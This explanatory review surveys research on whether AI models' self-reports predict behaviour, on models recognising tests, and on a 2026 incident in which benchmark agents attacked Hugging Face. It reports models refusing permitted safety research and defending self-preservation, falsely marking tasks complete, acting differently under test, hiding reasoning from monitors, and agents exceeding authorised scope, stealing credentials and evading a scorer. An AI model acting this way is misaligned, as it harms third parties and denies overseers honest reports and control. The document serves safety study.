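In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) removed that explanation by writing 300 items about things chatbots are known to do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers fell into five stable groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then replied to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample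 of the replies for the same five qualities.

The models' self-reports barely correlated with the human ratings, averaging 0.09 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Three LLM judges also rated the replies, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see.

Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, is the quality closest to what people mean by a careful chatbot. People's ratings of it were reliable enough to allow a correlation of nearly 0.8 with models' self-reports, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as about average, but people rated it among the most guarded.

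Verbosity had the best result, 0.40, but the interval for that figure includes zero. Even for verbosity, the models' claims hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, a broad quality of being engaged and helpful, models' self-reports correlated with LLM judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings of the same models at only 0.18. A company that checked its models' self-descriptions against LLM judges alone might think it had confirmed them. The difference between the correlations was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for testing several qualities, so the result needs to be replicated. It's still a reason to be wary of relying on LLM judges to check what models say about themselves.

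Broad statements like these may be too far from any particular reply. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) shortened that distance in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They reworded 155 statements from psychological questionnaires as tendencies in giving advice. For each statement, they wrote dilemmas in which a user must choose between an action that fits it and one that goes against it. After human checks, 2,262 dilemmas remained. Twenty-five models rated the statements and then advised the user, with instructions to recommend one of the two actions.

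All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness in the lower half of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The comparison used only dilemmas that divided human participants. This is sensible, because even a cautious adviser may recommend acting at once when nearly everyone agrees the situation calls for it.

The mismatch between the two levels is hard to interpret on its own. Mild disagreement with statements about impulsiveness doesn't imply that a model will recommend the impulsive action less than half the time, and that share depends on how the researchers wrote the dilemmas. The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on the midpoints of the two scales. Models with higher self-reported levels of a trait often didn't show more of it than other models. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably predict advice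 consistent with it, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), which reported that 24 models claimed 77.5% altruism and showed 65.6%. The 77.5% is the models' average rating of 15 statements, 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, rescaled as (5.65 − 1) / 6. The 65.6% is the share of selfless choices in 17 either-or scenarios, such as giving up a free Saturday to help a neighbour move. A rating of 5.65 isn't a prediction of choosing selflessly 77.5% of the time, and harder or easier scenarios would have changed the gap. Blandfort and Pawar's estimate of the flattering shift is more convincing because the answers to both of their questions are the same kind of number.

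Andric also found a correlation of 0.36 between the models' claims and their choices, which doesn't depend on how the ratings are converted into percentages. But with only 24 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so the claims might not predict the choices at all or might predict them fairly well. To discourage evasive answers, the scenarios had the model advise a friend, so the choices show how much altruism a model recommends to others. This may differ from what it does when it has something to gain.

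### When asking works better

Models can be very good at predicting their own refusals. In one test, well-calibrated models, meaning those whose stated confidence matched how often they were right, predicted with 98.3% accuracy once the 15% of predictions they were least sure of were set aside. A company could use these predictions to decide which requests need a closer look.

The accuracy figure doesn't by itself show self-knowledge. Almost every model refuses blatantly harmful requests and answers ordinary ones, so another model might predict the refusals equally well. The 150 requests left over also probably include many borderline ones, where a prediction would be most useful. Still, a company that only wants to know whether its model will refuse a request has little reason to care whether the accuracy comes from self-knowledge.

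Most of the earlier tasks asked a model to predict its response to a single request it could read, such as whether it would refuse. Here it has to predict how often it gives in to pushback across law questions, which depends on many conversations it can't see. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent its likely response to a prompt while processing that prompt, but has no comparable internal record of its long-run rates. Their experiments don't test this interpretation directly.

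*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on when self-reports work, because it varies the conditions one at a time. It tests 11 models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), a test of honesty about confidence, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. Each model did each task under 54 combinations of settings, such as different system prompts. The correlations show whether a model behaved differently in the settings where it described itself differently.

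The first comparison changed only how specific the questions were. Some came from the Big Five, a standard questionnaire about broad personality traits. Others were based on the theory of planned behaviour and were about a particular action in a particular situation, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were about 0.07.

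The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation, where the model couldn't see what it had said about itself.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the relationship disappeared. The models gave fairly similar self-reports in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). The questions seem to have influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Asking them just before a task might help steer a model, but it gives a misleading forecast, because users don't normally question a chatbot about its intentions before pushing back on its answers.

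For honesty, most of the relationship between self-reports and behaviour remained in a new conversation, though a few models account for most of it. This is the best example in these studies of a self-report that carries over. With tasks pooled for each model, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive relationship across conversations. Qwen 235B went from 0.72 to −0.14.

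On the implicit bias task, the more firmly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was, and this relationship was stable. The researchers expected this because similar findings exist for people who try to suppress a bias. An observer who knew about the relationship could use the self-report to predict behaviour well, but one who took it at face value would predict it less well than if they had never asked.

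Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models detailed characters to play, hoping that a fixed identity would connect words and actions across conversations. The characters generally made the self-reports more consistent, but they did not restore the connection between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving a chatbot a careful-sounding character may therefore change what it says about itself more than what it does.

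Many of the differences between the studies can be explained by how specific the questions were and whether the model was questioned and tested in the same conversation. Contreras asked about broad tendencies in fresh conversations and found no connection between models' answers and their behaviour, as did Kocielnik and colleagues. Specific questions aren't enough, since Taubenfeld and colleagues matched each dilemma to a statement and still found little connection. Blandfort and Pawar gave their models the most specific information possible, the test items themselves. The predictions improved, but they were still no more accurate than the models' predictions about AI agents in general. Specific information seems to help a model understand a situation much more than it helps the model work out how it differs from other models.

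The similarity between the question and the task probably matters too, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Predicting a refusal is similar to producing one, because both are short responses to the same text, whereas predicting an hour of work with tools is much less like doing it.

### The argument against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaires can't establish the safety of AI agents because they lack construct validity. A questionnaire score is evidence about an agent's safety only if it reflects how the agent would behave. But they say a model answering a questionnaire is in a very different position from an agent built on the same model, which receives different inputs, can take different actions, and gets feedback from its surroundings as it works. The answers can therefore stand in for the agent's behaviour only if the model can predict what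 it would do in that other position and tends to report it accurately. In their view, nobody has good grounds for assuming that it does both.

The first premise is right for claims about a particular system, but a questionnaire can have some use without meeting it. The answers models give when shown the exact items have a weak correlation with behaviour, which arises because the answers reflect what AI assistants generally do. Someone with no other information could use them for a rough forecast, just as apologies could predict harmlessness as long as every developer had the same habits. They would be a poor way to tell whether one model is more dangerous than the rest.

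The premise about agents doesn't explain the results in Blandfort and Pawar's study, although it is plausible and the comparison of chat refusals with tool calls supports it. If the gap between answering and acting were the main problem, self-reports should have done better on evaluations where the behaviour was a reply in text. Self-reports from a description averaged about 0.02 on the five evaluations of that kind and about 0.07 on the four that involved agents, a difference that means little with so few conditions in each evaluation. They failed even when the behaviour was choosing an option in a multiple-choice test. The conclusion therefore applies more widely than the argument for it, because self-reports can't be trusted for chatbots without tools either.

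The studies also don't establish whether models are unable to predict their behaviour or unwilling to report it. The evaluation with the forbidden tool suggests some unwillingness. When asked about themselves, models gave the same denial in every condition, but their answers about AI agents in general varied and had a correlation of 0.26 with their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around any unwillingness with a survey technique that lets respondents avoid admitting to a specific behaviour. The model is given a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would do, and the researchers compare the totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. On four evaluations with the smaller models, the resulting predictions had zero correlation with behaviour, so inability is probably a large part of the problem.

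The final premise is too strong if it covers every kind of question, because the refusal predictions and the honesty results show that some self-reports predict behaviour, at least for some models. A developer could establish this for its own system by asking the model how it would behave and measuring what it does in separate conversations. To claim that the model knows something about itself, the developer would also need to check that the model's answers about itself predict its behaviour better than its answers to the same question about AI agents in general. Until someone has compared a model's answers with its behaviour in separate conversations, its statement that it would never misuse a tool deserves almost no weight.

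Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also question whether behaviour carries over from one real situation to another, a doubt that applies to the obvious alternative of watching the model instead of asking it. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from the same descriptions, ran each tested model through them, and used the results to predict its behaviour on the real evaluations. The average correlation was only 0.14, lower than when models were asked about the exact items. For the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, it was much higher, at 0.56. It fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer also saw the original test material, because the imitations copied the look of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

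## Tests that a model may recognise

Like Blandfort and Pawar's imitation scenarios, most tests differ from the situations they are meant to represent, and a model may notice the difference. If it then behaves better, its test results will overstate how well it behaves with users.

### Recognising, saying and acting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Suppose testers put a password in an invented office worker's email and ask a model to sort the inbox. The model might recognise that the inbox is fake, and it might write "this looks like a test" in its reasoning. It might also leave the password alone for that reason, when it would have used it in a real office. Each of these can happen without the others. A model can also write that it is in a test when it isn't.

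*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what six open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) distinguish internally with what they write. The researchers used 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to calculate a direction in each model's activations, much as others do for refusal. At the best point in each model, this direction separated real users' messages from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7.

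The models rarely mentioned tests, however. An LLM judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show this awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation.

The internal signal doesn't prove that the model recognises a test either. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic and format, so a direction in the model's activations that responds to the style of an exam question would also separate them. But the results do show that little can be inferred about what a model's activations distinguish from its not mentioning testing.

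Training can also change how often a model mentions tests without changing much else. In the larger of two Olmo models, the internal separation was about as good after the first stage of chat training as after the last, while the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 3.4% to 6.1%.

### The indistinguishability result

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published in February, proves that under certain conditions no behavioural test can establish what a model will do elsewhere. The proof has three premises:

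- Testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour may depend on signs of testing, such as the wording of a system prompt.
- At least two possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently outside them.

It follows that no test of this kind can show which of the two models the testers have. The probability of any test conversation depends on how the testers choose their messages and how the model replies. The testers follow the same procedure with both models, and by the third premise both models give each reply with the same probability. Any set of results is therefore as likely from one model as from the other. The likelihood ratio is 1, and no way of scoring the results can identify the model better than guessing.

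The third premise already contains most of the conclusion. Two models could satisfy it without reacting to tests at all, if the testers never asked about a topic on which the models differ. A wider test would then find the difference. The second premise matters because it can make a wider test fail. If a model reacts to signs that accompany every test, adding more questions with the same signs won't reveal the difference.

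Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that had to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge always had blue guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that stood for real use. The first agent always avoided the lava, while the second took risky shortcuts when the guardrails were missing. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In simulated use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. The second agent could behave differently in tests without having any concept of a test, because it only had to react to the guardrails.

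The same paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the amount of information, in natural units, that the model's surroundings give about whether it is in a test. Suppose half of all interactions are tests and the best possible guess at whether an interaction is a test is right 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and V is at most 20 percentage points. Making tests harder to recognise therefore reduces the possible gap. But 20 points would be a very large gap for a serious harm, so even recognition slightly better than chance can matter.

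To show that a real language model can behave in this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-3B on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced real use. The model gave the right label for every new request when the system prompts were the same as in training, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases when they were reworded. In the reworded cases, two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and only one output contained a correct "comply". The model had learned to react to particular phrases more than to the idea of a test.

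The experiment proves that such models can exist. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces them, because the researcher planted the behaviour deliberately. Santos-Grueiro replies that the behaviour was easy to train, which counts against the hope that training favours simple, consistent behaviour. That is a fair objection to relying on simplicity alone, but training produces a behaviour more easily when it targets that behaviour.

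### How much a pass still shows

Failing to prove that a model is safe is different from having no evidence that it is. Santos-Grueiro accepts this and calls testing indispensable for finding failures. The theorem only rules out evidence that distinguishes between two particular kinds of model, and a test may still distinguish both from a third.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 models are safe, 15 are openly unsafe, and 5 are safe only when tested. The openly unsafe models pass a test 10% of the time, and the others always pass. On average, 86.5 models will pass: 80 safe, 1.5 openly unsafe, and 5 safe only when tested. Dividing each of the three counts by 86.5 gives the second row of the table.

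| Evidence | Safe | Openly unsafe | Safe only when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| One pass | 92.5% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Ten passes | 94.1% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| One pass on a test that is harder to recognise | 95.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% |

A single pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 80% to 92.5%, because it rules out most of the openly unsafe models. The probability that the model is safe only when tested also rises slightly, as a share of what remains. More passes of the same kind can raise the probability of safety to at most 94.1%, or 80 out of 85, because they leave the odds between "safe" and "safe only when tested" at 16 to 1.

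How much this should worry a developer depends on the initial size of the third group, which the test can't measure. If that group were one model in ten thousand, the ceiling would hardly matter. Evidence about its size has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training or activations.

The last row of the table assumes that models in the third group recognise the test only half the time. When they don't recognise it, they pass 10% of the time, like the openly unsafe models, so their overall pass rate is 55%. One pass now lowers their share from 5% to 3.3%. Ten independent passes would reduce their share almost to zero, but the results are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others built with the same software.

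Testers can also keep the task the same and vary the signs of testing. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) gives a formal argument for doing so. A system with a mistaken goal pursues it whether or not anyone is watching, while a deceptive system hides its goal when observed. The two can look alike to an observer, but only the deceptive system's behaviour should change when the signs of observation change. In practice, such a change would show that behaviour depends on the signs, but not that the model is hiding anything, because output can change for other reasons. The fine-tuned Llama model's output changed when the system prompt was reworded, mostly because its training was brittle.

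### A government test for sabotage

The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to make tests that models would find hard to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four 2025 models would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model, also Sonnet 4.5, wrote the users' messages and the results of tool calls. In one kind of task, the assistant had to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself. It could have sabotaged the work by quietly doing it badly, for example when generating training data. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether a user was present, and whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself.

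None of the four models had a confirmed case of sabotage. An LLM judge flagged a small share of runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms. In most of these, the model had given a reasonable justification for an action that wasn't ideal.

This is some evidence against a general tendency to sabotage such work. Of the three groups, it mainly lowers the estimated share of openly unsafe models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident nobody would catch it, or only after a trigger they didn't test.

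### Refusing to help with safety research

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research at all. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The purpose of the research mattered most. Models refused safety work, such as reducing self-preservation, far more often than general work, such as improving a model's mathematics.

A refusal here is ambiguous because very different dispositions could produce it. Sometimes the models' stated reason was that an AI system shouldn't help train itself without human approval, a caution many developers would welcome. At other times it was that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances and worth keeping. Defending self-preservation is close to what the research was supposed to reduce. A count of refusals doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The models' explanations may help to do so, but they are self-reports and need checking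 against behaviour.

The assistant refused about as often when the research concerned another model as when it concerned the assistant itself, which counts against simple self-protection as the cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because the assistant could have thought the other model was its replacement.

An open refusal is better than secret sabotage because the user can see it and give the work to someone else. But it also ends the run before the model has a chance to sabotage anything. The evaluator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, which sometimes worked. Runs in which the model never agreed to help don't count as trials of sabotage, so they don't lower the 3/n limit on the rate of sabotage.

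Some refusals weren't firm. When the models worked without a user, they could call a tool to report that a task was finished. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often called it without attempting the task, then sometimes did the work after two or three automatic reminders. A monitoring system that recorded only the tool call would have counted the untouched task as complete.

Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the test, twice declining to help the institute's staff with their real research. In one case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during tests. Sonnet agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, but the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

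### Checking whether a test looks real

The institute also measured how realistic its tests were. Its researchers started with real transcripts of institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for ordinary work. They summarised the tasks in these transcripts and had the simulation recreate them. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

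On these ordinary tasks, most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the simulation seems fairly convincing. A score well below 50% would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that is consistently wrong has detected a difference and misread it. The researchers also gave the models little help in finding differences, so the scores may understate what they could do.

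The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily and identified them accurately, often noting that the situations were unusually sensitive and the stakes unusually high. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to environment-driven awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation such as implausible tool results. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, similarly found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

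A test isn't necessarily misleading just because the task makes the model suspect it is being tested. If a company gave a model the same sensitive work, the model might be just as suspicious and behave just as well. This becomes less likely if models gradually learn that such work is routine and so grow less suspicious of real tasks.

Results from ordinary tasks show that the simulation can be convincing, but those tasks weren't designed to elicit sabotage. Models recognised the scenarios that did give them an opportunity for sabotage, so neither set of results shows what a model would do with that opportunity if it didn't recognise the test.

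In these checks, the researchers tested recognition by asking models a direct question. They also counted how often models mentioned a possible test or manipulation attempt without being asked.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing remarks. The models often said they might be in a test and then carried on as though the work were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its 0% isn't comparable with the other figures.

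### Changing the internal signal

If a model refuses partly because it recognises a test, weakening its internal signal that it is being tested should make it refuse less. Researchers can try this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations as it writes. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used steering to lower the rate at which QwQ-32B's output on HarmBench showed awareness of being tested from 22.9% to zero, and raised it to 54.7% by steering the other way.

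Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with things like fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more.

The most obvious explanation is that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test. Another possibility is that suppressing the features made the model worse at noticing suspicious content in general, including genuine scams, and that it misbehaved for that reason.

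Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). A neuron here is a single number inside the model that contributes to its activations. The researchers looked for neurons whose values differed in sentences that mentioned a test. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average value from the rest of the reasoning, so that its value no longer changed when a test was mentioned.

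Between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark, and fixing 5,000 neurons lowered that share to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused harmful requests less often, especially when the researchers fixed more neurons.

Little of the drop in QwQ's refusal rate comes from the model no longer mentioning tests. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the rate from 56.5% to 46.4% on questions where QwQ mentioned no test before or after the change. Fixing 30,000 randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

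The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the neurons' combined contribution to the refusal direction. This restored about half of the lost refusals. They could therefore divide the original fall into three parts:

| Possible source of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Missing remarks about testing | 4–10% |
| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 48–57% |
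| Weaker unstated awareness or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper estimate, and its margin of error includes zero. The third could be the behaviour that testers worry about or an unrelated side effect. The results come from one model, and the method assumes that one direction at each stage of processing captures the relevant part of refusal.

Even so, they are a strong reason not to treat a fall in refusals after steering as a measure of how much a model was changing its behaviour for the test. About half of the fall in QwQ came from steering weakening refusal directly, which could also happen in a model that refuses just as often in real use as in tests.

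### Whether mentions of testing are a reliable cue

A model's remarks about being tested might still be a useful warning, since they are easy to count. In a forum post, Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. It found that newer open-weight models make such remarks more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. How useful the remarks are depends partly on what the model thinks is being tested.

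In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sorted a model's remarks about testing into types. They chose 55 harmful prompts because these provoked many such remarks, and collected 500 replies to each from Qwen3-32B.

| What the model wrote about testing | Replies | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
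| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Counting all remarks about testing together would combine replies with compliance rates ranging from 42.6% to 79.8%. Some of the difference arises because blatant prompts make both refusals and remarks about safety tests more likely. But among replies to the same prompts, the model still complied 32 percentage points more often when it mentioned a test of ability than when it mentioned a test of safety.

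To find out whether a model's remarks about being tested affect refusal, the researchers took reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with such a remark, and let the model continue. The refusal rate differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper's results paragraph gives the opposite direction for this effect from its abstract and discussion, probably because it labels refusal rates as compliance rates. If so, a remark about a safety test makes refusal more common than a remark about an ability test does. The experiment used a general remark about testing as its baseline, so it doesn't show what effect either remark has compared with no remark.

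Deleting a remark was less informative, because Qwen wrote another of the same type in 66% of the continuations. This suggests that the prompt and the earlier reasoning had already led Qwen to make such a remark. A remark that affects the reply when researchers insert it can therefore still be mostly a by-product when the model writes it unaided.

The effect also seems to be small in most models. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff on eight open-weight models and four benchmarks. Inserting remarks partway through the reasoning had almost no effect, and removing them had a small one. Replies with and without spontaneous remarks differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

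Jonnalagadda's study covers 32,170 runs, but it is a self-published draft by one author, so its results deserve less weight than its size suggests. Six models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often on prompts that another research group had labelled as tests than on prompts labelled as real use. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic and format, so the models may simply be more likely to refuse the kinds of request that appear in tests.

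Two of the six models changed how often they refused when the system prompt announced an evaluation. In the final experiment, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose by about 5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by about 7. An early result suggested that stated awareness of being evaluated explained Qwen's change, but the result disappeared when Jonnalagadda repeated the analysis on new prompts. This failed replication is probably the most useful part of the study, because Jonnalagadda had fixed the analysis in advance.

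A model's remark that it may be in a test is good evidence that it has considered the possibility, but poor evidence that it would behave differently in real use. Testers can compare replies that contain such a remark with replies to the same prompt that do not, and a large difference is a reason to distrust the overall score. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test in both sets of replies and mentioned it in only one.

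A model's silence about testing is even harder to interpret. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum essay, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. It also reports that Anthropic's later model Mythos showed signs of reacting to tests with no trace of this in its reasoning. If that second-hand account is right, a model that mentions testing less often could be recognising fewer tests or just not mentioning the ones it recognises.

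Frequent mentions of testing can also be a practical problem. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

The count also depends on whether the observer reads the model's original reasoning or the summary that some companies show users instead. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8 and found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the originals but only 2.6% of the summaries, so an outside researcher who saw only the summaries would have missed about half of the cases. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt might be a manipulation attempt, appeared in 53% of the originals and 29% of the summaries.

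## What agents wrote and did in use

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to build. In July 2026, agents in two cybersecurity evaluations went beyond their assigned tasks and acted against real organisations and people. Neither case was ordinary customer use, but the records show what the agents did when their actions had real effects, and they include written reasoning in which the agents may have given their reasons for acting.

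### What written reasoning can reveal or leave out

A model on a long task writes its plan in its reasoning, because a plan with many steps is easier to follow once written down. An agent may also write that a server is off limits just before connecting to it. The tool call alone wouldn't show that the agent knew about the restriction.

A model computes things in its activations that it never writes down. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the right answer to every worked example was "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "(A)" more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, and using a hint takes little reasoning. A plan that takes days is probably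 harder to carry out without writing any of it down.

A model may also tailor its written reasoning to a reader. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could keep cheating but stop writing about it. That year, several of the company's researchers also co-authored a paper that called monitoring reasoning valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

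Some evidence was reassuring. An OpenAI study, summarised in PulseAugur's *OpenAI finds frontier models struggle to hide reasoning from monitors*, found that reasoning models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. The model's official documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misconduct from the model's reasoning.

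This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

A fall in flags is weaker evidence of good conduct when the model's reasoning also reveals less. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, but Sol wrote enough for a monitor to flag 80 of them and Astra only enough for 40. The flags would halve with no improvement in conduct. How much this matters depends on how far the flags relied on reasoning rather than actions. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries, which makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

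Future designs may put less of the reasoning into text. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Safety experts worried less about Astra than about later models from other companies, whose reasoning people might not be able to read at all.

### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

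On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a stated flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

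At first, outsiders had little evidence about the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers and might not have considered this cheating.

The agents' reasoning contradicts the second part of that account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the original reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that agents often wrote that their actions were unintended or out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

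The agents' main goal was to access or learn about an automated scorer, rather than to get answers. They believed it would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a secret string the wrong way. The group had already worked out how to produce the strings, and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

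The agents attacked a company partly to get around a scorer that they believed read transcripts. OpenAI had never set up such a scorer, and records of the agents' network traffic could hardly have revealed that they believed in one.

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Many agents had both motives, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis. METR's account better explains why agents continued after the group could produce the strings.

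The motive counts are less reliable than they appear. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol label the transcripts, and they didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one summary it failed to state plainly that an agent had been deceptive. Apologies can mislead LLM judges, and an agent's justification of its own conduct may mislead them too.

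### Ethical doubts in the reasoning

Some agents questioned whether the attack was ethical. One called it malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher through a hacked account to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the Hugging Face credentials.

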